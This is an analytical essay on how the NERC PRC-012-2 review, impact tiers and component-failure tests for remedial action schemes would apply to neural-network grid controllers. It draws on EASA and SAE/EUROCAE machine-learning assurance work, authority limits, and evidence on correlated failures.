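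An owner might also answer the item with "Not Applicable", which NERC allows when an item does not apply to a particular scheme. The coordinator should refuse that answer, because the reviewer needs the item to work out what the scheme will do, whether it uses a table or a neural network.

The coordinator's checklist in Attachment 2 needs less rewriting, because most of its twelve items concern effects on the grid. For example, the reviewer has to verify that the scheme's actions meet their objectives and happen quickly enough, and that the owner has identified what happens if the scheme operates wrongly. These checks also make sense for a neural network. Two items concern arming, which the plant's network does not have. Another requires that the logic match the desired actions to the right events and conditions. A reviewer can confirm this for every row of a sixteen-row table, but can only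 check samples of the network's behavior.

### Evidence in place of logic and settings

Aviation regulators have met the same difficulty. Conventional aircraft software can be certified partly because engineers can trace its source code to a stated functional requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft standard from the two aviation standards bodies, explains that people cannot directly understand a finished machine-learning model or trace its details to functional needs. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, addresses this difficulty with what it calls learning assurance. Its concept paper of March 2024 sets objectives for the data, the training and the finished model, so the applicant has to justify how the model was developed as well as how it performs. EASA (2026) justified this approach in a paper for Asian and Pacific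 regulators, writing that the behaviour of a learned model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it.

Reviewers of remedial action schemes can inspect the logic table directly, so they have never needed evidence of how the engineer learned to write it. For the plant's learned controller, they would need at least five things in place of logic and settings: the reward, the training data, the simulator, the exact version of the model, and its known failures.

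The reward is the shortest of these and perhaps the most informative. Suppose the owner set a penalty of 250 points for overloading the surviving line and one point for each megawatt tripped. If a line fails while the plant is sending out 800 MW, the network must trip 300 MW to protect the other line, which incurs a penalty of 300 points. Doing nothing incurs 250. Training will therefore push the network towards doing nothing whenever the flow is above 750 MW, where the danger is greatest. A reviewer could find this mistake with simple arithmetic, but tests at flows below 750 MW would not reveal it. EASA's nearest equivalent to the reward is the loss function, the quantity that training is meant to minimise, and the applicant has to explain how it relates to the measures of performance.

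The training data show which conditions the network was trained on. EASA expects applicants to document where the data came from and whether they are complete and representative. One method it suggests is to divide the conditions into boxes and count the cases in each. If the plant's owner divides total output, regional demand, voltage at the plant and flow from the neighbouring area into ten ranges each, there are 10,000 boxes. A million training cases would average 100 per box, and the reviewer would look for empty boxes. The method works only for a handful of quantities, because using all 200 measurements would give far too many boxes to fill. EASA accepts that judging completeness usually takes a lot of expert work.

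Reinforcement learning complicates the review because there is no fixed data set to inspect. The training program generates cases as it runs, and they depend partly on the actions the unfinished policy tried. The owner would have to describe how the program draws its cases, including which lines fail, how often and at what loading. For instance, if every simulated failure began with all eight units available, the reviewer would know to test the network with some units out for repair.

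A description of the simulator should include its simplifications. Justin and Paternain, for example, replaced the full grid calculation with a trained classifier, and a reviewer who received only the finished policy could not know this. EASA prefers test data from real operation, supplemented by artificial data where appropriate, but the emergencies that matter most here are rare, so the plant's owner will have few real cases to offer. As an exception, EASA allows surrogate models, which imitate a slower calculation, to be tested entirely on data from an accurate simulation. Zhou and Zhu's load-shedding networks might qualify because they imitate an optimisation, but the plant's network would not, since it doesn't imitate another calculation.

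The version matters because the other evidence applies to only one set of weights. EASA expects applicants to keep the data sets, the model and the data-processing tools under version control. If an engineer rounds the weights to run the network on a smaller processor, the applicant has to document the change and assess its effect on the model's behaviour. The owner could record a digital fingerprint of the network file so that a technician at the plant could confirm that the installed network is the one the coordinator approved.

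Known failures are the most awkward part of the review, because R3 requires the owner to resolve each issue. If the coordinator objects to row 8 of the table, the owner can correct it without changing the other fifteen rows, but retraining a network that fails in 40 of 100,000 test cases may change its actions in cases it used to get right. SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning in terms of "performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which means that somebody sets a tolerable error rate in advance, but PRC-012-2 has no such rate. A coordinator could approve the network with 40 known failures only by deciding that those failures do no serious harm, or that something outside the network will stop them.

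### Why the reviewer needs its own test cases

EASA also wants a mathematical limit on how much worse a model may perform in service than in training. If G is the difference between the two error rates, N the number of independent training cases and d a measure of the model's complexity, one such limit is

G < √{[d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)] / N},

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For the plant's network, take d as 120,000, or about one for each weight. With 10 million training cases and 99% confidence, G is below 0.25. So a network that overloaded the line in 0.1% of training cases might, as far as this formula can show, do so in a quarter of new ones. To bring the limit down to one percentage point, the owner would need about 15 billion cases. EASA concedes that the limits for large neural networks are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data.

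A separate test set does much better, because the calculation does not depend on the size of the network. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 independent test cases are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point at the same confidence. This holds only if nobody has used the cases in training and they resemble what the grid will produce. One percentage point is also a wide margin for a controller that should almost never fail.

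For safety-related uses, EASA expects the test set to share no data with the training set. It also notes that correcting a model after a failed test may invalidate the test set, so the applicant needs a new one. An owner who keeps retraining until the network passes has in effect trained it on the test. The simplest safeguard is for the coordinator to hold the test cases and draw new ones after each failed attempt.

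### How far aviation has got

Aviation's rules for AI are still unfinished. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the agency opened its first regulatory proposal on AI for three months of comment in November 2025, and that the proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. According to EASA, the proposal responds to the EU AI Act and should eventually allow the use of AI in other areas of aviation. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* adds that a second proposal was due in 2026. The group that helped write the first included the US Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing, Thales and Amazon, so companies that may later seek approval under the rules helped draft them. This is common in standards work, and NERC's drafting teams also consist of industry experts, but it makes an independent reviewer more valuable.

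Aviation guidance has only recently begun to cover reinforcement learning, which produced most of the grid controllers described earlier. The 2024 concept paper deals mainly with models trained on prepared data sets, and under it EASA will not accept models that keep learning in service. EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of the paper in June that adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, with comments open until 12 August. The first issue of the SAE and EUROCAE standard excludes reinforcement learning. It covers only models that learn offline from labelled examples, and only up to the middle of aviation's five levels of criticality.

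That standard is also late. Its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the two bodies were aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the responsible committee's web page, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

Of the learned grid controllers discussed so far, Zhou and Zhu's networks probably fit the standard's first edition best, since they learn from solved examples. The plant's network does not fit it. A grid regulator could borrow the aviation requirements on data, versions and independent testing now, with few changes. It would have to write much of the detail on rewards and simulators itself, or wait.

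### Can coordinators judge the evidence?

One objection to having reliability coordinators review learned controllers is that they lack the skills. NERC envisages a review panel with expertise in planning, operations, protection, telecommunications and equipment, but does not list machine learning. It also says it does not expect a coordinator to have more information or ability than its registered role implies. A coordinator may ask planning coordinators or regional technical groups for help, but they may be no better able to examine a training run.

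The objection is right about skills, but it doesn't show that somebody else should make the decision. Attachment 1 already lets the coordinator bring other organisations into the review without giving them a vote. An outside laboratory could check the training records, run the controller on the coordinator's test cases and report, for example, that it overloads line B in 40 of 100,000 cases. Coordinators already know how to judge whether those 40 cases matter, because that is a question about the grid. The owner should probably pay for the laboratory and the coordinator should choose it, since a laboratory that depends on owners for its next contract would lose some of the independence NERC wanted.

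Four months may be too short to test a learned controller, correct it and test it again, but the two sides can agree on a longer schedule. Staff and computers would be harder to find. A coordinator that reviews several schemes in one meeting would need both for weeks of simulation, and the standard provides no money for them.

Reviewers may also struggle to get access to the model, because the owner may have bought the controller from a vendor who treats the weights and training data as trade secrets. The coordinator can request any information that bears on reliability and withhold approval until it gets an answer. NERC classes any failure by an owner to supply the dossier or resolve the issues before putting a scheme into service as a severe violation, with no lower grade. But these duties fall on the owner, who may have no contractual right to the information either. A utility that plans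 to buy a learned controller should settle access to this information before signing the contract.

EASA has a workable rule for models bought from a vendor. The applicant must prepare its own test set, whatever the vendor supplies. For many of the training objectives, the vendor's documents can count as evidence, but if they are insufficient, the applicant must meet those objectives itself. The rule allows a vendor to withhold information, but applicants may then be unable to get its product approved.

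A laboratory can do much of the testing without the weights. The vendor could install the policy on a sealed computer at the laboratory, and the laboratory would send it grid conditions and record its actions. At 1,000 queries a second, a million cases take about 17 minutes. This is enough to estimate error rates and to search for interactions like the one between the north and south lines. Rare failures are harder to find this way, because a search that uses the weights can work towards a bad case instead of waiting to hit one by chance. A mathematical proof about the network's behaviour also requires the weights. The computer must not send the test cases back to the vendor, because the vendor may train the next version on them.

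Reviewers could not detect a bad reward function directly with any of this access. The vendor would have to disclose the reward function and the list of simulated contingencies, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement. That is a modest demand, since a competitor would learn far less from this information than from the controller's weights.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how well reliability coordinators or utilities could audit a learned controller. ERCOT's work on machine learning recommendations for its operators suggests that at least one coordinator has some relevant staff, but using a model is a different job from examining one that someone else trained. Aviation authorities have much longer experience of certifying software, but they have not settled what such a review requires. In its paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA listed among the open questions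 what expertise, audit access and test evidence an authority needs, and which parts may need independent assessment.

A coordinator that cannot judge the evidence can still withhold approval, because R3 requires the owner to satisfy the coordinator that it has resolved every issue. Approving some good controllers would then take longer than it should, which is a real drawback if they would have tripped fewer generators than the schemes they replace. Withholding approval is still a better default than approving a controller because nobody on the panel knew what to ask.

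## Can a learned controller be placed in a consequence tier?

A coordinator can work out how much harm the plant's network would do by tripping the wrong units, or none, even if it cannot predict when the network will trip them. PRC-012-2 already sorts schemes by this kind of harm. Its lower tier, limited impact, is for schemes that "cannot, by inadvertent operation or failure to operate, cause or contribute to" any of six outcomes on the bulk grid: cascading outages, uncontrolled separation into islands, generators falling out of step (angular instability), voltage instability, voltage collapse, and oscillations that do not fade quickly enough.

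NERC relaxes two requirements for limited-impact schemes. It waives the tests of what happens when a single component of the scheme fails or malfunctions, because passing them would complicate the design for little benefit. It also requires the owner to run a functional test only every twelve years instead of every six. The reliability coordinator still reviews the scheme, the owner still analyses each operation, and the planning coordinator checks every five years that the scheme still belongs in the tier. An owner may propose the limited-impact designation, but the reliability coordinator decides.

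One of NERC's examples, a scheme that cuts generation to relieve an overloaded line, is close to the eight-unit plant. The scheme's owner would have to show that the grid can do without that generation if the scheme trips it unnecessarily, and that the overload does no harm outside a contained area if the scheme fails to act. To show this, the owner needs to know the most the scheme can do and what happens if it does nothing, but not when either will occur. Timing is the hardest thing to establish about a neural network, so tiering should carry over to learned controllers better than the review of logic and settings does.

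### Regional classes and Order 837

The tier grew out of two regional classes, one of which was WECC's "local area protection scheme". A scheme qualified if its failure to operate would not violate the region's performance criteria or cause the loss of at least 300 MW of load or at least 1,000 MW of generation. Because this test considers only failure to operate, a learned controller that did no harm when idle but could wrongly trip half a region would pass. WECC's class is therefore a poor model for learned controllers.

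The Northeast Power Coordinating Council (NPCC), WECC's counterpart in the northeast, had a better category, Type III. It covers schemes whose misoperation or failure to operate has no significant adverse impact outside the local area. Significant adverse impacts include instability, voltages or line loadings beyond emergency limits, and an unacceptable loss of load. NPCC defines a local area by how electrically confined it is and sets no size in miles or megawatts.

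NPCC's members approved the latest revision of Directory 7, its rules for remedial action schemes, on 23 October 2025. *Summary of Changes to NPCC Regional Reliability Reference Directory # 7* (2025), by Ontario's grid operator, IESO, lists no change to Type III. The revision mostly concerns monitoring. For example, a scheme's direct-current supply must now have its own alarm at an operations centre staffed around the clock.

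Older schemes in either class became limited impact automatically when PRC-012-2 took effect. A new learned controller has no earlier classification, so it cannot qualify this way. WECC's *Western Interconnection RAS Review* explains that authority to approve schemes in the west has passed from WECC to the reliability coordinators. The definition they apply contains no megawatt figures.

The standard could have included a fixed line between significant and limited impact, as NERC's earlier technical report, *Special Protection Systems (SPS) and Remedial Action Schemes (RAS)* (2013), proposed. Under that proposal, a scheme would be significant if its failure or inadvertent operation could cause the loss of at least 300 MW of load, or of more generation than the largest single source in the interconnection. It would also be significant if either could cause growing oscillations or a loss of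 synchronism between parts of the grid that each contain more than one plant. The criteria were meant to avoid arguments over what is "wide" and what is "local".

Before approving PRC-012-2, FERC asked whether NERC should add a definition of limited impact to its official glossary. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency in the Northwest, wanted a definition requiring that a limited-impact scheme affect only a local area defined by its owner and not the bulk grid of any adjacent company. In Order No. 837, FERC declined to require a definition because schemes vary so much and only one standard uses the term, but it did not rule out requiring one later.

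FERC also determined that a limited-impact designation does not exempt anyone from the planning standard TPL-001-4. For certain common contingencies, that standard allows no more than 75 MW of load loss beyond the customers whose own supply failed. Putting a learned load-shedding policy in the lower tier would therefore not allow it to shed more load. A successor standard, TPL-001-5.1, has been in effect since July 2023, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2023).

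### The worst action and the worst inaction

NERC notes that the worst inadvertent operation is often the one in which every programmed action happens at once. The plant's network can trip any of 256 sets of units, so for this network that would mean tripping all eight units, or 800 MW.

Now suppose the owner adds an authority limit, a fixed bound enforced outside the network. A counter in the trip circuit lets through the first three trip commands and blocks the rest. Three units are enough for every row of the original table. The number of sets the network can still trip, including the empty one, is

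1 + 8 + 28 + 56 = 93,

and the largest removes 300 MW. To study them all with both lines in, with line A out and with line B out, under 20 combinations of plant output and regional demand, an engineer needs 93 × 3 × 20 = 5,580 simulations. A computer can run these without anyone opening the network file. Somebody still has to choose the 20 combinations well, but that is equally true of a conventional scheme.

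A computer could also simulate all 256 sets, so for a plant this small the main benefit is the drop from 800 to 300 MW. The number of sets matters more for a larger fleet. A controller that can trip any of 40 units has more than a trillion possible sets, while limiting it to three units leaves 10,701.

With the limit, the controller can also satisfy the word "cannot" in the definition. Testing can show only that the network rarely trips four units, with some margin of error, and not that it never will. A counter that blocks the fourth command prevents this whatever the network's weights are.

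Grid operators already cap how much load and generation a scheme may shed. *Making Full Use of Transmission Capacity* (Levitt, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a presentation for FERC's staff, reports that the Southwest Power Pool allows a long-term scheme to shed at most 200 MW of load and 600 MW of generation. California's grid operator, CAISO, limits load shedding to 250 MW after a single contingency. CAISO's *Planning Standards Remedial Action Scheme Guidelines Update* also refers to a 1,150 MW limit on tripping generation when one element fails, which is about the output of one major unit. The unrestricted network would exceed the Southwest Power Pool's limits but not California's, and the limited one would stay within both.

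The authority limit does not protect the grid when the network fails to act. If the plant is sending out 800 MW, line A fails and the network does nothing, line B carries 60% more than its rating. If line B then disconnects, the grid loses all 800 MW. In a grid that can absorb a sudden loss of 300 MW but not 800 MW, the limit alone would not qualify the controller for the lower tier. The owner would also have to show that operators could reduce the plant's output before line B overheated.

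Setting the limit at exactly three units also has a drawback, because the counter would prevent the network from tripping a spare unit in case a breaker sticks. A limit of four would allow that, but it would raise the number of sets to 163 and the worst action to 400 MW.

The network qualifies for the lower tier because the counter enforces the limit, but that tier waives the tests of what happens if the counter fails. With a broken counter, the network can trip all eight units again. The waiver should therefore not cover the counter, and the owner should test it at least every six years even if the rest of the controller is tested only every twelve.

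### The limit must add up over time

A limit on each decision is not enough. If the network decides once a second and may trip three units each time, it can trip all eight of the plant's units in three decisions without exceeding the limit.

Small actions can accumulate quickly. Justin and Paternain's policy sheds load in steps of 5%, so in a region with 2,000 MW of load, one action could shed at most 100 MW. Ten in a row would shed about 800 MW if each took 5% of the remaining load, or 1,000 MW if each took 5% of the original load. Either way, the total would pass WECC's old 300 MW threshold by the fourth action.

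The counter should therefore add up everything the controller has tripped since an operator last reset it. If the counter cleared itself, say every ten minutes, a faulty network could still remove the whole plant in a little over 20 minutes. Requiring a person to reset the counter prevents this, but if the network rightly trips three units after a line failure, it can do nothing about a second emergency until somebody clears the count. That is probably acceptable for the plant, because the remaining output is at most 500 MW, which one line can carry. Operators would have to reset the counter before they restarted the units.

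Controllers that adjust output both up and down need a limit on a different sum. Let uₜ be the change in megawatts that the controller orders at step t. Limiting the net change, |Σuₜ|, would allow the controller to raise a generator by 20 MW and lower it by 20 MW every couple of seconds indefinitely, since the net change keeps returning to zero. If that cycle matched one of the grid's natural oscillation frequencies, it could sustain the kind of oscillation that the definition of limited impact rules out. A limit on total movement, Σ|uₜ|, over a set period would prevent this, as would a cap on the number of reversals.

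### When the largest action is not the worst

For a controller that only trips generators, the harmful outcomes mostly come from tripping very many units, which leaves the grid shorter of generation, or very few, which leaves more power on the surviving line. Topology switching actions can't be ordered from least to most in this way.

Suppose two short lines and one long line connect the same pair of substations and carry a total of 300 MW. Each short line is rated at 150 MW and the long one at 350 MW. Power divides among the lines according to how easily each carries it. If each short line takes twice as much as the long one, the flows are 120, 120 and 60 MW.

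| Lines opened | Short line 1 | Short line 2 | Long line | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 MW | 120 MW | 60 MW | None |
| One short line | Open | 200 MW | 100 MW | 50 MW on short line 2 |
| Both short lines | Open | Open | 300 MW | None |

Opening one line causes an overload, while opening two avoids it but leaves the supply dependent on a single line. An authority limit of one switching action would let the controller cause the overload but not open the second line to relieve it. If the limit were two actions, a coordinator who studied only the largest permitted action would miss the overload.

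A scheme can have large consequences without tripping any generation or load itself. A PDHonline training course describes an example from the 2011 blackout in southern California. As other equipment failed, one transmission path ended up carrying all the power flowing into the San Diego area. The overload triggered a scheme that opened the ties to the neighbouring grid, and San Diego lost power seconds later. The scheme appears to have worked as its designers intended, so the event shows how large the consequences can be even without a malfunction. If the scheme were rated only by the generation and load it could trip directly, its worst action would have counted as zero.

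The controller from the earlier example, which moved 100 MW from the north line to the south line, also tripped nothing, but it disarmed another company's scheme. The words "contribute to" in NERC's definition cover that case, because a later line failure could start a cascade that the disarmed scheme would have prevented. Megawatt thresholds would not cover it, but Bonneville's rejected definition might have, since the switching affected a neighbour.

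The coordinator therefore has to study every action a topology controller is permitted to take, and the number of actions grows fast as the controller is allowed to rearrange more substations at once. In a grid of 100 substations with six elements each, a controller that may rearrange one substation has up to 6,300 alternatives to the present layout. Rearranging two at once allows about 20 million, and three about 40 billion.

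A practical way to place the controller in a tier is to limit it to a fixed list of switching actions. If the owner and the coordinator agree on 50 actions, and a device outside the policy allows only one to be in effect at a time, there are 50 altered layouts to simulate. Allowing two at a time adds at most 1,225. The policy still decides which action to use and when, so learning keeps some of its value, but the controller can no longer use the unusual combinations that make topology control attractive. An owner who wants those combinations should expect the controller to be placed in the higher tier.

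### How reliance raises the tier

The harm a controller causes by failing to act depends on how heavily operators load the grid, and they load it more heavily because the controller is there. Without any scheme, the plant would have to stay at or below 500 MW, and at that level a controller that did nothing would do no harm. If the controller fails to act, line B is left 10% over its rating when the plant runs at 550 MW and 60% over at 800 MW. Since the heat in a line rises with the square of the current, at 800 MW line B would produce about 2.6 times as much heat as at its rating, and operators would have less time to step in.

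Such reliance is the usual purpose of a scheme. Levitt and colleagues illustrate it with a 1,000 MW customer. Conventional planning requires three 500 MW lines, so that two can carry the load if one fails, but two lines are enough if a scheme cuts 500 MW of the customer's demand after a failure. Their presentation cites CAISO's estimate that schemes allowed 21,000 MW of new renewable generation and storage to connect in California.

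The rated capability of some major transmission links already assumes that their remedial action schemes work. AESO's *Major WECC Remedial Action Schemes (RAS)* (2026), a list from Alberta's grid operator with entries dating from 2007, notes that the link between Alberta and British Columbia needs remedial actions to achieve its rated capability. The list includes one scheme, at a pair of large transformers, because the scheme's failure may cause cascading.

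A learned controller could start in the lower tier and later need a higher one, even if its weights never change. Suppose the plant's controller performs well for three years, and the owner cites that record to justify adding two units. The plant can now send out 1,000 MW over the same two lines. If one line fails and the controller does nothing, the other carries twice its rating. The authority limit would also have to rise from three units to five, since the controller must now be able to remove 500 MW. The three-year record is weak evidence that the controller can handle this, because it may include only one or two line failures, all at lower flows.

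The rules would catch the higher authority limit, because NERC treats changes to a scheme's actions as functional modifications. They would be less likely to catch a rise in loading alone. If the network entered service with the plant held to 600 MW and operators later allowed 800 MW, the network and its three-unit limit would stay the same, so the planning coordinator might not recheck the tier for up to five years.

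Planning studies may not reveal the problem either. NERC and a group of grid operators told FERC that planners must assume, under TPL-001-4, that all schemes operate correctly. Some parties asked FERC to confirm that this is allowed, but FERC declined to interpret the standard. If planners make that assumption for a learned controller, their models will show a secure grid at 800 MW because they include no case in which the controller fails to act.

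The remedy is to attach a maximum flow to the designation. For example, the coordinator could approve the plant's network as limited impact up to 600 MW and require a new study before operators go higher. This would cost little compared with ending reliance on the network later. A scheme at the Artificial Island nuclear site in New Jersey had been managing stability limits since 1987. In 2013, the grid operator PJM set out to remove the need for it, which took until 2020 and required $275 million in transmission upgrades, according to Levitt and colleagues.

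### Controllers that fail together

PRC-012-2 assigns tiers one scheme at a time. This makes sense if schemes fail for unrelated reasons, and NERC describes them as "unique and customized assemblages" of equipment. Learned controllers may not be unique, because a vendor could train one policy in one simulator, adjust it slightly for each customer and sell it to ten plants.

Suppose each of the ten has an authority limit of 300 MW and qualifies as limited impact. A distant short circuit causes a brief voltage dip that all ten can measure, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly tripping three units in response. The chance of all ten making this error would be 1 in 10³⁰ if their errors were independent, but it could be close to 1 in 1,000 if the errors came from the same gap in the training data. If all ten made it, the grid would lose 3,000 MW at once, more than two and a half times CAISO's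 limit for the loss of a single element.

FERC has already accepted a similar argument about cybersecurity. NERC's cybersecurity standards put most of the grid's computer systems in a low-impact tier with fewer requirements. In an order approving stricter rules for that tier, FERC (2026) agreed that a coordinated attack on many of these systems could have a much larger effect than the tier implies. The new rules require companies to authenticate remote users, protect their login information in transit and detect malicious communications. The case for counting the combined effect of learned controllers is arguably stronger, because controllers that share a flaw could fail together without an attacker if a disturbance exposes it.

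To assess related controllers as a group, coordinators would need information they do not currently collect. The database in PRC-012-2 records each scheme's name, owner, dates, purpose, initiating conditions, actions and tier, but not who supplied the software. For learned controllers, it should also record the vendor, the simulator and the policy from which the installed version was derived. A coordinator could then add up the authority limits of related controllers that would be exposed to the same disturbance, and judge them as if they were one controller. If the group spans several coordinators' areas, the coordinators would have to share these figures, because a loss of generation affects the frequency of the whole interconnection.

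This would produce awkward cases. With a group limit of 1,150 MW, three plants could each run the vendor's 300 MW controller in the lower tier, but a fourth would bring the total to 1,200 MW. The coordinator could move all four to the higher tier, which would impose new tests on three owners who had changed nothing. It could instead deny the lower tier only to the fourth, which is simpler to administer but exempts the three earlier controllers from the component tests even though they share the flaw. Moving all four is the sounder choice, and an owner who wants to avoid the risk of being moved can buy a controller that someone else trained.

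## What does the component-failure test show when nothing has broken?

A controller in the higher tier must pass the two component tests that PRC-012-2 waives for limited-impact schemes. Both tests assume that one component of the scheme has gone wrong. In Part 4.1.4 of Requirement R4, a component malfunctions and makes the scheme act when it should not, and in Part 4.1.5, a component fails when the grid needs the scheme. The owner documents both cases for the initial review, and the planning coordinator repeats the analysis at least every five years.

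After an inadvertent operation, the grid must stay stable without cascading, and line loadings and voltages must stay within their limits. After a failure to operate, the grid must still meet the planning standard's requirements for the event that the scheme handles. In NERC's example, a short circuit would make a power plant unstable, so a scheme trips one unit to keep the others in step. If one broken relay prevents that trip, the plant becomes unstable and the scheme fails Part 4.1.5.

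### How a conventional scheme passes

Owners can pass Part 4.1.5 with any of the usual remedies for dependability: duplication, tripping more than necessary or an automatic backup. NERC also accepts backup by operators, if the equipment can withstand the overload until they finish. For Part 4.1.4, owners can prevent the false action by voting, or show that the grid tolerates it.

PacifiCorp, a utility in the western United States, uses both duplication and voting in the remedial action scheme at its Jim Bridger coal plant in Wyoming. The plant has four 530 MW units and sends most of its power west over three long lines. Faults occur on the surrounding lines about 0.8 times a week. After the worst ones, a generator must be off the grid within five cycles (83 milliseconds), which leaves about 20 milliseconds for the scheme itself. If PacifiCorp loses the scheme completely, it has to cut the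 plant's output to 1,300 MW.

*PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS* (Miller, Schloss and colleagues, 2009) describes two identical systems, C and D, with three controllers each. Within a system, the controllers vote on their inputs, calculations and outputs, and no unit trips unless two of the three agree, so one faulty controller can neither cause nor prevent a trip. C and D have separate batteries, and either can trip units without the other. The scheme can still reach a decision unless four particular devices fail at once.

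In tests, the duplicate systems, C and D, "quite often" chose different actions, mainly because their instruments gave slightly different readings near a threshold. If C tripped one unit and D another, the plant would lose two units instead of one. The designers therefore added two supervisory processors, which compare the planned actions before any line fails and let the healthier system act if those actions differ. WECC recommends at least an alarm for such mismatches. *Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2021) reports that the scheme entered service in 2009 and that its actions still come from studies of predefined conditions.

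### Six copies of one mistake

Suppose PacifiCorp loaded the same neural network onto all six controllers. A line fails in conditions that the training cases did not include. The plant needs to trip a unit, but the network's output is to trip none. The three controllers in C agree, as do the three in D, so the supervisory processors find no mismatch. No alarm sounds because none of the scheme's equipment has failed.

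The planning coordinator's tests would not reveal the mistake either. The coordinator removes one controller from the analysis, then one battery, then one communication channel. Each time, the remaining equipment delivers the network's output on schedule. The scheme can pass both tests without anyone checking whether that output is right.

A conventional scheme can fail like this too. If an engineer enters the wrong number of units in row 10 of the eight-unit plant's table, every controller will have the same wrong row. The reviewer who reads the table and the technicians who test the logic are meant to find such errors, so the component tests don't have to. A neural network has no table that a reviewer can read, so the checks that supplement the component tests are much weaker.

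The standard's current wording makes this worse. The previous version, PRC-012-1, required the grid to withstand a scheme's inadvertent operation without specifying the cause. PRC-012-2 narrowed the requirement to inadvertent operation caused by one malfunctioning component, so that owners could rely on voting to prevent it. That was sensible for conventional schemes, but a learned controller can trip the wrong units without any malfunction, so the older wording would suit it better.

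Voting can even produce an action that no controller chose. Suppose slightly different measurements lead three copies of the eight-unit plant's network to choose to trip units 1 and 2, units 2 and 3, and units 1 and 3. Each choice removes 200 MW. If the controllers vote on each unit separately, all three units get two votes, and the plant loses 300 MW. Voting on the measurements first, as at Jim Bridger, avoids this because all three copies then receive the same inputs, but it also means they will make the same mistakes.

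### What a second network would add

An owner could instead train a second network separately and install both, so that either can trip the units. How much this helps depends on how often both fail in the same case. Let p be the chance that one channel fails when the grid needs it, and β the share of those failures that come from a cause common to all channels. The chance that all n channels fail together is roughly

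P = βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ.

With p at 1%, the results are:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two channels | Three channels |
|---|---|---|
| None (fully independent) | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| All (copies of one network) | 1% | 1% |

If even 10% of channel failures have a common cause, two channels are about eleven times as likely to fail together as they would be if they were independent. A third channel then adds almost no protection, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common cause.

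The classic evidence on shared errors comes from a 1986 experiment with ordinary programs, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, the programs ran on a million random cases. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

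If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 cases, but they did so in 1,255. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Students who had not spoken to each other made the same mistakes. For example, more than one checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot 180 degrees.

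Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticism was inaccurate. A recent rerun is more useful here than that dispute because separately trained neural networks replaced the students. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents built on 23 models from several developers. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

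Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that decided by majority failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. So separately trained networks can be useful as a second opinion, but an owner who multiplies their failure rates together will greatly overstate how reliable they are as a group.

These experiments concern programs, not control policies, and nobody appears to have published a joint failure rate for separately trained grid controllers. Two policies trained in the same simulator, with the same reward and the same list of contingencies, probably have more in common than two programs written from one specification. Showing that the policies look different is not enough either. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that measures of diversity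 between AI-written programs do not show whether the programs fail independently.

Testing can't fully establish that the two policies fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. A grid company can easily run millions of simulated cases, which helps, but if the simulator is wrong, both policies may have learned the same error, and the test will not expose it.

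A scheme that uses two networks also needs a way to resolve disagreements between them. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and any difference between them turned the signals red. A railway can stop its trains, but a remedial action scheme has no equivalent safe action, since both tripping and not tripping can do harm, so something other than the two networks has to decide.

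### Treating the policy as a component that can do anything

The component tests become useful again if the reliability coordinator counts the policy as a single component, however many controllers run it, and assumes the policy could output anything within its authority limit. NERC's list of typical components includes the devices that process a scheme's logic but not the logic itself. But under NERC's rules the coordinator has the final say on what counts as a component, so it could probably adopt this approach without a new standard.

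For the eight-unit plant with a three-unit limit, Part 4.1.4 would then require the grid to withstand the loss of any three units while both lines are healthy. Jim Bridger has similar limits. Its logic can trip at most two of the four coal units in one scan of its inputs, and a neighbouring utility's scheme can trip at most two of them within 30 minutes.

Part 4.1.5 is harder to pass, because the authority limit does not help if line A fails at 800 MW and the network does nothing. A second copy of the network would also do nothing, and tripping one more unit than the network selects would still leave line B 200 MW over its rating. Of the remedies that NERC accepts, only a backup independent of the network is sure to work. Operators could serve as that backup if line B can carry the overload long enough for them to act. Otherwise the owner needs an automatic fallback.

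With a small change, the old scheme already gives the owner one. One second after a line fails, a conventional relay measures the flow on the other line. If the flow exceeds 500 MW, the relay trips as many full units as necessary. The table shows what happens when line A fails at 640 MW, with six units at 100 MW and one at 40 MW.

| What the network trips | Flow on line B | What the fallback trips | Final flow |
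|---|---|---|---|
| One full unit and the 40 MW unit | 500 MW | Nothing | 500 MW |
| Only the 40 MW unit | 600 MW | One full unit | 500 MW |
| Nothing | 640 MW | Two full units | 440 MW |
| Three full units | 340 MW | Nothing | 340 MW |

The fallback leaves a good decision unchanged and corrects one that trips too little. It cannot correct the mistake in the last row, where the network has needlessly removed 160 MW, because a tripped unit takes time to return to service. The authority limit therefore has to keep that mistake tolerable.

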